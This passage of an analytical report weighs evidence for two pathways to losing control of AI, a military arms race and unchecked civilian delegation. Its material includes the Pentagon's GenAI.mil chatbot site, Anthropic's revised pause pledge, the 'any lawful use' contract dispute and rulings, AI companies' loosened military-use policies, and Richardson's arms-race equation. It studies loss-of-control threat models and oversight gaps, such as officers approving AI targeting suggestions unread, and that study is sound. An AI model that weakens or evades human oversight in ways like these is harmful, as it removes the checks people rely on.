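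An indicator that can't distinguish between the pathways may still be evidence that control is at risk. Suppose rapid growth in data-centre spending is 90% probable if at least one pathway is strong and 30% probable if neither is. An analyst who had given each pathway an independent 50% chance of being strong would raise both probabilities to 60% after seeing that growth. She would have more reason to worry about losing control, but no reason to think the military pathway more likely to be strong than the other.

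### Capability, spending and revenue

More capable and cheaper models make AI attractive to almost any organisation. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks with many steps, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it replaced that policy. An insurer can use such a model to settle claims, and an army can use it to sort intelligence reports. How long they let a model work before a person checks the result would be more informative than whether they use one. If armies allowed a day and insurers ten minutes, armies would have delegated more, but the analyst would still need evidence that they did so because they feared a rival.

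Data centres also serve both kinds of customer. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on why firms and states fail to coordinate, concludes that inspectors could not enforce limits on AI by monitoring electricity use, because an operator could attribute the consumption to cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing or ordinary cloud services. If outsiders can't be sure that a data centre is running AI at all, they can't tell from its size whether the AI is military.

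Computing capacity reserved for classified work would be better evidence. If the probability of a sharp rise were 60% in the arms-race world and 20% in the delegation world, the likelihood ratio would be 3. It would not be much higher, because people also do paperwork on classified networks. The Pentagon's budget request for computing capacity would therefore be more useful to outsiders if it gave separate figures for each network and purpose.

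Revenue is slightly stronger evidence of delegation than of military demand, since firms that hand work to AI pay for it. But customers who check every answer also pay, and their money helps train models that armies later license. The share of revenue from systems that act without approval would be better evidence of delegation, and the share from defence customers would be better evidence of military demand. A company's market value is less specific than its revenue because investors price in all future customers at once. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026 and later about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

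### Export controls, rhetoric and contracts

Companies and armies use the same advanced chips, so a government might restrict exports to protect its own industry or to hold back a rival's weapons. Some people also support the controls without wanting AI development to speed up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants the United States to keep them while it seeks cooperation with China on AI safety and the industry slows down. A ban on sales to named military buyers would reveal more about a government's motive than a ban on sales to a whole country. It would suggest that the government feared a rival's army, but it would not show that the government had rushed AI into its own.

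Talk of a race with China is common in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024, a commission that reports to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing "geopolitical rivals". President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

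These speakers are mostly talking about who builds the most advanced AI, not how fast armies deploy it. They may also have commercial reasons to talk about China, because a company that wants less regulation can argue that regulation would help a rival country. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That would not rule out the arms-race pathway, since a state can rush out of mistaken fear, as happened with the missile gap. But it does mean American speeches are poor evidence of what China is doing. Rhetoric is more informative when it accompanies a decision that sacrifices something, for example when a minister cites a rival's progress in an order that cancels a safety test.

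Governments buy large amounts of most things, so the number of contracts they sign with AI companies does little to show which pathway is more likely. Counting contracts also gives a tax office's chatbot the same weight as software for a military targeting staff. The terms of the contracts would distinguish the pathways better. A contract that shortened testing so that a weapon could enter service before a rival's would be evidence for the arms race pathway, while one that let a welfare office's software refuse claims without review would be evidence for the delegation pathway.

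### Chatbots for defence staff

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial chatbots, can look like evidence of an arms race because the military runs it and officials promote it in military language. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff, "By mastering this tool, we will outpace our adversaries," according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer, who reported more than 2 million users in one week, answered calls for an AI slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

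The work looks much more like civilian office work. When the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to the site on 31 August, it described the tool as suited to "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Large employers with no military rival are giving their staff similar tools. For example, the accounting firm KPMG is making Claude available to all its employees, who number more than 276,000, according to Anthropic. A defence ministry outside any AI race might well buy chatbots for its staff too, so the table gives this indicator a probability of 0.8 in the delegation world.

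The speed of the rollout is mixed evidence. The site opened less than two months after the order to launch it, which suggests haste. But *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made its agreement with OpenAI in 2025 and added ChatGPT only after months of security testing. A department willing to take almost any risk to get ahead might have skipped some of that testing. However, the Pentagon already had Gemini, so it lost little by waiting for a second chatbot.

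Office and operational uses are also becoming harder to separate. A Pentagon task force works alongside military units and builds tools on GenAI.mil, the targeting system Maven and a data platform. Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, described two of these tools in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. One cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. The other cut the time to write a report for the White House's football World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The cyber tool may be close to military operations, while the reporting tool would suit any police control room. An outsider who knew only that the Pentagon task force had built two AI agents could not see this difference.

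The Army also has a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star, which tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, reducing the demands on senior colleagues. If new recruiters relied on it instead of learning the rules, the Army would lose a skill in the way that Kulveit and colleagues describe for civilian institutions, and foreign rivals would have played no part in the loss.

GenAI.mil would be useful for the comparison only if the Pentagon published usage figures by task and by command. Heavy use by combat staff for work that affects operations, together with an order to skip checks because of a rival, would support the arms-race pathway. A finding that clerks send out most drafts unread because reading them takes too long would support the delegation pathway.

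### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if models improve faster than safeguards, in wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. People disagree about how firm a promise this was. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

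On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
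| It has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk | Match their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the situation a race would produce. Anthropic remains free to pause in that situation. It added a statement saying so in April, which it regarded mainly as a clarification. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

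Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

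All of this fits a commercial race. It fits a national one nearly as well, because a "competitor" could be an American company that might take Anthropic's customers or a Chinese one whose models might help an army. Anthropic names no rival country in its announcement, but it complains that policymakers now prioritize AI competitiveness and economic growth, which they may do partly because of rivalry with China. In an essay nine months later, Amodei called a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real" and rejected a halt to AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. That essay is only weak evidence of what the company was thinking in February.

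Anthropic's weakening of its promise to pause is also an imperfect guide to its behaviour. In November 2026, although the promise did not require it to, the company postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, paused the general release of new advanced models, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research. Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, according to Scripps News.

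The pledge governed how a developer trains and releases AI, while both pathways concern how people use it. Its removal is most relevant to the danger that automated AI research will outpace its safeguards, which belongs to neither pathway. A change that applied to only one group of customers would better distinguish the two pathways. For example, dropping a safety test only for models sold to armies, at a government's request, would be evidence for the arms race, while dropping it so that businesses could run agents without supervision would be evidence for delegation.

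### Counting the same evidence twice

Weak indicators can seem conclusive when an analyst counts the same evidence more than once. Three independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Even odds become 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%. If the three indicators are instead reports of one announcement, they multiply the odds only by 2, which gives about 67%. Once the analyst has read one report, the other two are just as likely under either hypothesis, so each has a ratio of 1.

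The launch of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is an example. The Ritz Herald, ExecutiveGov (*War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*) and Asianet Newsable (*US War Dept launches ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*) all relied on the Pentagon's own announcement. Asianet Newsable took its article from a syndicated feed and changed only the headline. All three articles list planning, policy, logistics and administration, in that order. Shared wording is often the easiest way to tell that several reports have one source.

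Different facts can also share a cause, which is harder to notice. Suppose a commercial AI boom is 80% probable if civilian delegation is strong and 40% probable if it is weak. During a boom, rising capability, data-centre spending and revenue each have a 90% chance of appearing. Without a boom, that chance is 10%. The chance of seeing any given one of them is then 74% if delegation is strong and 42% if it is weak, a ratio of about 1.8.

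An analyst who multiplied the three ratios would get about 5.5. But the chance of seeing all three signs is about 58% if delegation is strong and 29% if it is weak, so the correct ratio is 2. Further signs of the boom could not raise the ratio above 2, because they could at most make her certain of the boom.

Readers could make the same mistake with the table at the start of this section by multiplying the ratios for export controls, rhetoric, government contracts and defence chatbots as if they were independent. The product is about 2.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 71%. But all four indicators could follow from a single decision in Washington to treat AI as a contest with China, in which case the combined ratio could be much closer to 1.5. A simple precaution is to group indicators by their likely cause and estimate one ratio for each group.

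### If economic and military motives have merged

Narrower indicators are useful only if economic and military motives are distinct. Dasdan argues that with AI they have converged. Inspectors can distinguish nuclear power from nuclear weapons to some extent, because power stations use low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. AI has no such dividing line, since a better model for companies is also a better model for armies. He also thinks either motive alone would keep the race going. Firms would still race for customers if states agreed to stop competing, and states would press ahead even if firms agreed to slow down.

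He uses game theory to explain why commercial and military races look so similar. In both, each competitor does better by speeding up, whatever the others do. All would be better off if everyone held back, but nobody can enforce an agreement. A company that cuts testing to win customers and a state that cuts testing to beat a rival therefore respond to the same kind of incentive and leave similar evidence.

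If Dasdan is right, some questions about motive have no answer. The savings alone might have been enough to make the imaginary navy stop approving its drone flights, and so might the presence of a rival. If each was enough, removing one would not have changed the decision, so asking which one caused it would be pointless.

His argument is more convincing about building AI than about using it. He describes civilian and military AI as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", but an inspector could record that context. An insurer and an air force may license the same model, yet only the air force connects it to a list of targets. His main real-world example also suggests that military and commercial motives can sometimes be separated. Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, which he attributes to the pressure of war, not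 to commerce.

The evidence for convergence is also limited. Dasdan reasons mostly from the nature of the technology and does not measure how firms or ministries make decisions. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against a theory in which speeding up is always advantageous, although six weeks is too short to refute it. Convergence therefore seems to be a good explanation for indicators of AI supply, such as data-centre spending and capability, but a weaker one for individual deployments.

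If no indicator could separate the motives, though, it would be more useful to ask where harm would occur than which force drives deployment. An analyst would ask how much damage a system could do before anyone noticed, whether people could still do the work without it, and who had the authority to switch it off. Software that controls a power grid would be a greater concern than software that orders tyres for an army, regardless of who installed it or why.

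The choice of remedies would change as well. Treaties between states and regulation of companies would each leave one of the two pressures, commercial or military, in place. Rules for particular uses would apply whatever the motive. For example, they could require a person to approve every strike, or insurers to keep enough trained staff to settle claims by hand. But governments would still have to know where AI was in use and whether anyone was checking it.

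## What AI companies' changes of military policy show

Usage policies, AI companies' published rules for how customers may use their models, are easier to study than most evidence about military AI because anyone can compare an old version with a new one. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each relaxed their restrictions on military use. But a usage policy shows only what a company permits, and permission is the lowest of the five levels of adoption. The permitted military uses may never happen, and an army can rely heavily on a model even if its developer forbids some uses.

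### Old wording and new

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No developing or using weapons, but no mention of the military |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers, including governments | Selected agencies may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remain |
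| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for military purposes or espionage | Same text, but Meta waives the ban for US security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of banned uses, but a promise of "appropriate human oversight" |

OpenAI lifted its military ban without announcing it, and the news site The Intercept noticed the new wording two days later. OpenAI then said that it wanted clearer rules and was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. The remaining ban on weapons didn't stop OpenAI from agreeing in December 2024 to help the drone maker Anduril improve systems that defend against enemy drones.

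Anthropic made its exceptions by contract, without changing its general policy. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon's suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had apparently loosened its military terms a second time, unless it had never counted authorised attacks as "malicious". Outsiders learned of the later terms mainly from a lawsuit, so a company's public policy can be a poor guide to what it permits.

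Meta's ban had already failed to stop at least one military project. Days before the waiver, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model. This use was unauthorised, but Meta couldn't prevent it because anyone can download Llama.

Google had adopted its list of banned uses in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyse drone video. When Google dropped the list, two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead AI development. Five months later the Pentagon signed its prototype agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

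### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

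On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The district court pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

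Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and made it formal on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may set limits at all.

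The Pentagon's side has a reasonable case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. However, the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

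### One win and one defeat in court

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
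| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Court's view of the motive | Punishing public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation remains in force |

The broader definition of who can pose a risk largely explains why the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

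The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The district court had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

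On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

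The courts' disagreement about motive affects what other suppliers should expect. If the Pentagon was punishing criticism, a company might be able to keep similar limits if it didn't argue about them in public. If the Pentagon was responding to the refusal itself, any company that insists on limits could face the same treatment. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals court's reading could let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions it dislikes.

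### New suppliers for the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) noted that Anthropic was not among them. The Pentagon then added Oracle, which is probably why Kane and Chaudhry count eight. They write that only one developer previously had authorisation for the most highly classified networks.

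The Pentagon now has several sources of advanced language models, so losing one matters less. The eight companies on the list do not provide eight interchangeable models, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are there largely as cloud providers and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker.

In June a presidential memorandum directed officials to end contracts with companies that limit how the Pentagon can use their technology. Kane and Chaudhry see problems with letting private companies make such policy decisions, but they object that the government now rewards suppliers for imposing fewer limits while it lacks the capacity to check what any of them deliver.

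### Whether permission or use came first

If companies usually changed their policies before the military adopted their models, the changes might help to predict adoption. The known dates give a mixed picture:

| Company | Policy change | Earliest known military work | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | DARPA project, disclosed January 2024; ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, August 2026 | Probably the DARPA project, then the policy, then ChatGPT |
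| Anthropic | June 2024 | Military use of Claude, some time in 2024; Claude Gov, March 2025 | Unclear |
| Meta | November 2024 | Defense Llama, a military version by the company Scale AI, announced the same day | Development must have begun before the announcement |
| Google | February 2025 | Pentagon cloud agreement, 2022; Gemini on GenAI.mil, December 2025 | Cloud services, then the policy, then Gemini |

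In an April 2026 order, the appeals court judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with "various military operations" in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges gave no month, so the first use could have come before or after Anthropic's June announcement.

Because of secrecy, military work may have begun before its earliest known date. A single leak could therefore show that the work preceded a policy change that seemed to come first, but later disclosures can't reverse the order when the work is already known to have come first. About two years passed before the public learned even the year in which the Pentagon began using Claude in operations.

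Slow approvals can also delay military use long after a company permits it. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and that computing facilities for classified systems can take more than two years. Vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months. A company that lifted a ban in January 2024 might have had no model on a secret network until well into 2025, even if officers wanted one immediately.

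### Tight limits and deep integration

Anthropic is the clearest case of a gap between policy and use. At the start of 2026, a ranking of developers by how freely their published rules allowed military work would have put Google above Anthropic, because Google no longer listed any banned uses. Yet Claude was reportedly already part of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting system, while Google's best-known military product was a chatbot for unclassified office work.

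Anthropic's limits mattered little to Claude's integration, partly because they covered only fully autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. They did not cover most of what the military wanted, such as summarising intelligence, searching databases and ranking possible targets for an officer to approve. It mattered more that Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance and that its partners Palantir and Amazon had places on the secret networks. The limits were also only contractual, so Claude would not necessarily have refused a request that broke them.

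The ban on autonomous warfare also would not have stopped a targeting officer from approving 200 of Maven's suggestions in a shift without reading them, because a person would still have been formally in charge of every strike.

Michael has described Anthropic's terms as much more restrictive, telling CNBC on 20 November that they ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both accounts may be partly right. Anthropic offered to drop most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, so the terms in force in January 2026 probably contained some. But a ban on battlefield management would be hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven, or with Michael's own memo, where he wrote that the main contractor's terms clearly permitted the use Anthropic had questioned.

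A government's ban on an AI system can also be a poor guide to whether it uses the system. US forces reportedly used Claude against Iran during the six-month phase-out after Trump's order. In April, news reports cited by the district court said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The Pentagon later set 30 September as the deadline for ending all work with Anthropic. In November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do, which leaves open whether the Pentagon was still using Claude for other purposes.

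### Why the companies moved

The companies could have had several reasons for changing their policies, and each reason would leave somewhat different evidence:

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Which companies move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Before bids for contracts | Allows whatever buyers need | Those with models to sell to governments |
| Political pressure | After a demand or threat | Repeats the government's terms | Those that most need its goodwill |
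| Conviction about national security | After a rival's progress, with or without a contract | Names the threat but keeps limits that leaders believe in | Those whose leaders already held such views |
| Legal tidying | After military work has begun | Clarifies or narrows an old ban | Those with existing military customers |

Pressure from the Trump administration can't explain the first three changes. OpenAI and Anthropic acted months before the November 2024 election, and Meta acted the day before it, though Meta may have wanted goodwill from whoever won. Pressure explains the 2026 changes much better, because the Pentagon dictated the wording of a clause and punished Anthropic for rejecting it, and the companies that signed in May knew this.

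Revenue probably influenced the companies that sell access to their models. It is a less convincing explanation for Meta, which gives Llama away, and for Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It may have hoped to gain civilian customers or keep its staff by refusing, but it was taking a large financial risk.

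OpenAI's DARPA project and Google's earlier cloud work are consistent with the companies changing their policies to cover work they were already doing. Meta's waiver was announced on the same day as a finished military product, so it also looks more like a public notice of an existing arrangement than a new decision. Revenue could still be a motive, since companies usually make such changes so that they can sell more.

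Writing about democracies cost Google nothing, so its executives might have done it whether they were worried about China or only wanted contracts. Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of conviction because it was expensive, and because Amodei had made similar arguments in private emails. But Anthropic had been supplying defence agencies for about two years, so its refusal suggests a belief in two particular limits, not a general reluctance to help the military.

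No single explanation covers every change, and only some of the explanations involve fear of a foreign rival. If an analyst thought such changes were 90% likely in a world with a strong military arms race and 75% likely in one where civilian delegation dominated, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2. That would raise her probability of the arms-race world from 50% to about 55%. Multiplying by the ratio once for each company would overstate the evidence, because a developer that sees its rivals accept military work has more reason to do the same.

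### Fewer supplier limits, more state leverage

The changes are much better evidence about who sets the limits on military AI. Between 2023 and September 2026, some control passed from suppliers to the state. In 2023 OpenAI and Meta prohibited military use outright, and Google refused to build weapons. By the end of September 2026 the Pentagon required suppliers to accept any lawful use, the president had ordered an end to contracts with companies that resisted, and an appeals court had allowed the government to keep Anthropic out of defence work.

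Wei and Shu warn of leverage in the opposite direction, where a supplier can gain power over a military by threatening to withdraw a model that officers have come to depend on. In this dispute, Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the government, not Anthropic, cut ties. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The power Wei and Shu describe depends on the supplier having few competitors, and the May agreements reduced that power further.

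The government's leverage also affected civilian work. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. But the leverage had limits, since Anthropic did not give in and the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos within two months.

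The change removes a possible safeguard against loss of control. A developer may know about failures in its model that a commander does not, and a ban on unreliable uses can keep those failures from happening in combat. The safeguard was already weak because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. The loss would be more serious if a supplier with access to usage records had to give up its right to object.

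The changes are very poor evidence that armies are delegating decisions on the battlefield. Under "any lawful use" terms, the supplier will not object to an autonomous weapon, but this doesn't show that anyone has built or approved one. US law and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons still apply. An officer could approve 200 AI suggestions without reading them as easily under Anthropic's terms as under the new ones, so the change doesn't make this noticeably more or less likely.

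### Oversight clauses in contracts

Contracts can be vague about human oversight, though they should reveal more than public policies because they bind a particular customer and can override the general rules. In late February, as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work and published part of the text. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A few days later, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

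The condition in the weapons clause matters because the Pentagon writes its own policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves every shot. The June memorandum ordered a revision of that directive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and give its reasons. This requirement does not oblige the Pentagon to get their approval. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive, OpenAI's limit could loosen without any change to the contract.

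Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, according to a news article in the court record. He was criticising a competitor on the day his own company lost the government's business, so his judgement should carry somewhat less weight. OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. If that works as described, OpenAI could notice misuse that Anthropic could not see. The published extract doesn't show how much those employees will see or whether they can intervene.

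Most of the other contracts remain unpublished, and the published extracts may be unrepresentative. Suppose ten companies have contracts, five with strong oversight clauses and five with weak ones. If four of the strong clauses and one of the weak ones are published, outsiders will conclude that 80% of contracts have strong clauses when only 50% do. Clauses revealed through litigation are less subject to this bias because the company doesn't choose which ones to reveal. But the Anthropic case has revealed only one supplier's main terms, and a supplier willing to sue the Pentagon is unusual.

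Even a complete set of contracts would not show what officers do. A unit that checks every suggestion and a unit that checks none would probably both have contracts requiring a human decision, so that clause could hardly help to distinguish them. A clause is more useful if it creates a record, for example by requiring the contractor to log how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected suggestions.

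Contract clauses about a system's design can be useful too. Wei and Shu think the system itself should prevent a model's output from triggering an attack directly, and that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. An inspector could test such a clause by feeding the system a simulated target and seeing whether it would fire without approval. The test would not show whether the person giving approval had thought about the decision, so the inspector would also need the review log.

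## Evidence that would point to a military arms race

Two states are in an arms race when each one's deployments respond to the other's. If both were buying military AI quickly only because it had become cheap, they would not be in an arms race, even if the buildup were dangerous, because neither would slow down when the other did.

### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, turned this idea into an equation in the 1930s:

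dx/dt = ky − ax + g

A state has x weapons, and dx/dt is the rate at which that number grows. Its rival has y weapons, and k measures how strongly the state reacts to them. Weapons cost money to buy and maintain, so the term ax slows growth as the arsenal gets larger. The term g covers everything that makes the state arm regardless of its rival's weapons, which for Richardson meant grievances and ambitions. For military AI, g would also include cheap commercial models, lessons from other countries' wars and the wish to save on staff.

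Suppose two states each have 10 autonomous weapons, each faces a rival with 20, and a is 0.1 for both. One state reacts only to its rival (k = 1, g = 0), while the other ignores its rival (k = 0, g = 20). Both add weapons at a rate of 19 a year, so an analyst who saw only their arsenals could not tell them apart. They would behave differently if their rivals had more or fewer weapons:

| Rival's weapons | Growth per year if k = 1, g = 0 | Growth per year if k = 0, g = 20 |
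|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 40 | 39 | 19 |

The state that ignores its rival is heading for 200 weapons (g ÷ a), 20 times as many as it has now, but it is not in an arms race.

The rival has a matching equation, with its own reaction strength, l, and its own brake, b. Both arsenals keep growing if the reactions outweigh the brakes, meaning k × l is greater than a × b, and level off if k × l is smaller. Richardson meant this as a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think, so the model is a way to organise evidence rather than a forecast.

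The equation also counts weapons without regard to how safe they are. Two states could race while testing every drone thoroughly. The arms-race pathway also requires them to cut safety work, so the best evidence would show a state shortening its tests because of its rival's actions.

### The dispute over the term

Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. An essay in Foreign Policy (2019) had already called the phrase "both wrong and counterproductive". Scharre still saw military competition over AI as dangerous, because states that merely believed they were in a race might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

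In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in late 2025, Scharre said that AI accounted for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He thought militaries were really competing over which could reorganise enough to use the technology. An article from the think tank CEPA says that profit drives most AI development, and that people can pick statistics to support almost any account of who is winning.

The 1% figure is a good argument against a spending race but a weaker one against a race to deploy, because software is cheap to copy. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on Maven, its main targeting system. That is about 0.13% of one year's $1 trillion budget, yet Maven supported strikes throughout the war with Iran. Scharre's "adoption competition" would also be an arms race in Richardson's sense if each side adopted AI faster because the other did.

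### Five indicators

The five indicators below all concern weapons and armies, so civilian delegation alone would not normally produce them, though other causes could. The ratios again compare the arms-race world with the delegation world and are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Evidence that would separate the pathways well | Ratio | Evidence public by December 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
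| Money | A sharp rise in money obligated for autonomous weapons | 4 | A very large request that Congress has mostly not funded | 1.5 |
| Approvals and waivers | A waiver that gives a rival's weapon as the reason | 20 | Rules for telling Congress about waivers | 1 |
| Testing | An order to shorten a weapon's trials to beat a rival | 50 | A test office with half its former staff | 2 |
| Deadlines | A fielding date set to match a named rival's programme | 5 | Short deadlines and general talk of a race | 2 |
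| Chinese procurement | Requests that follow a US programme and counter it | 6 | Thousands of requests for military AI | 1.5 |

Multiplying the ratios in the last column would give 9, which is too high. Multiplying assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but most of the American evidence comes from the policies of one defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

### Money for autonomous weapons

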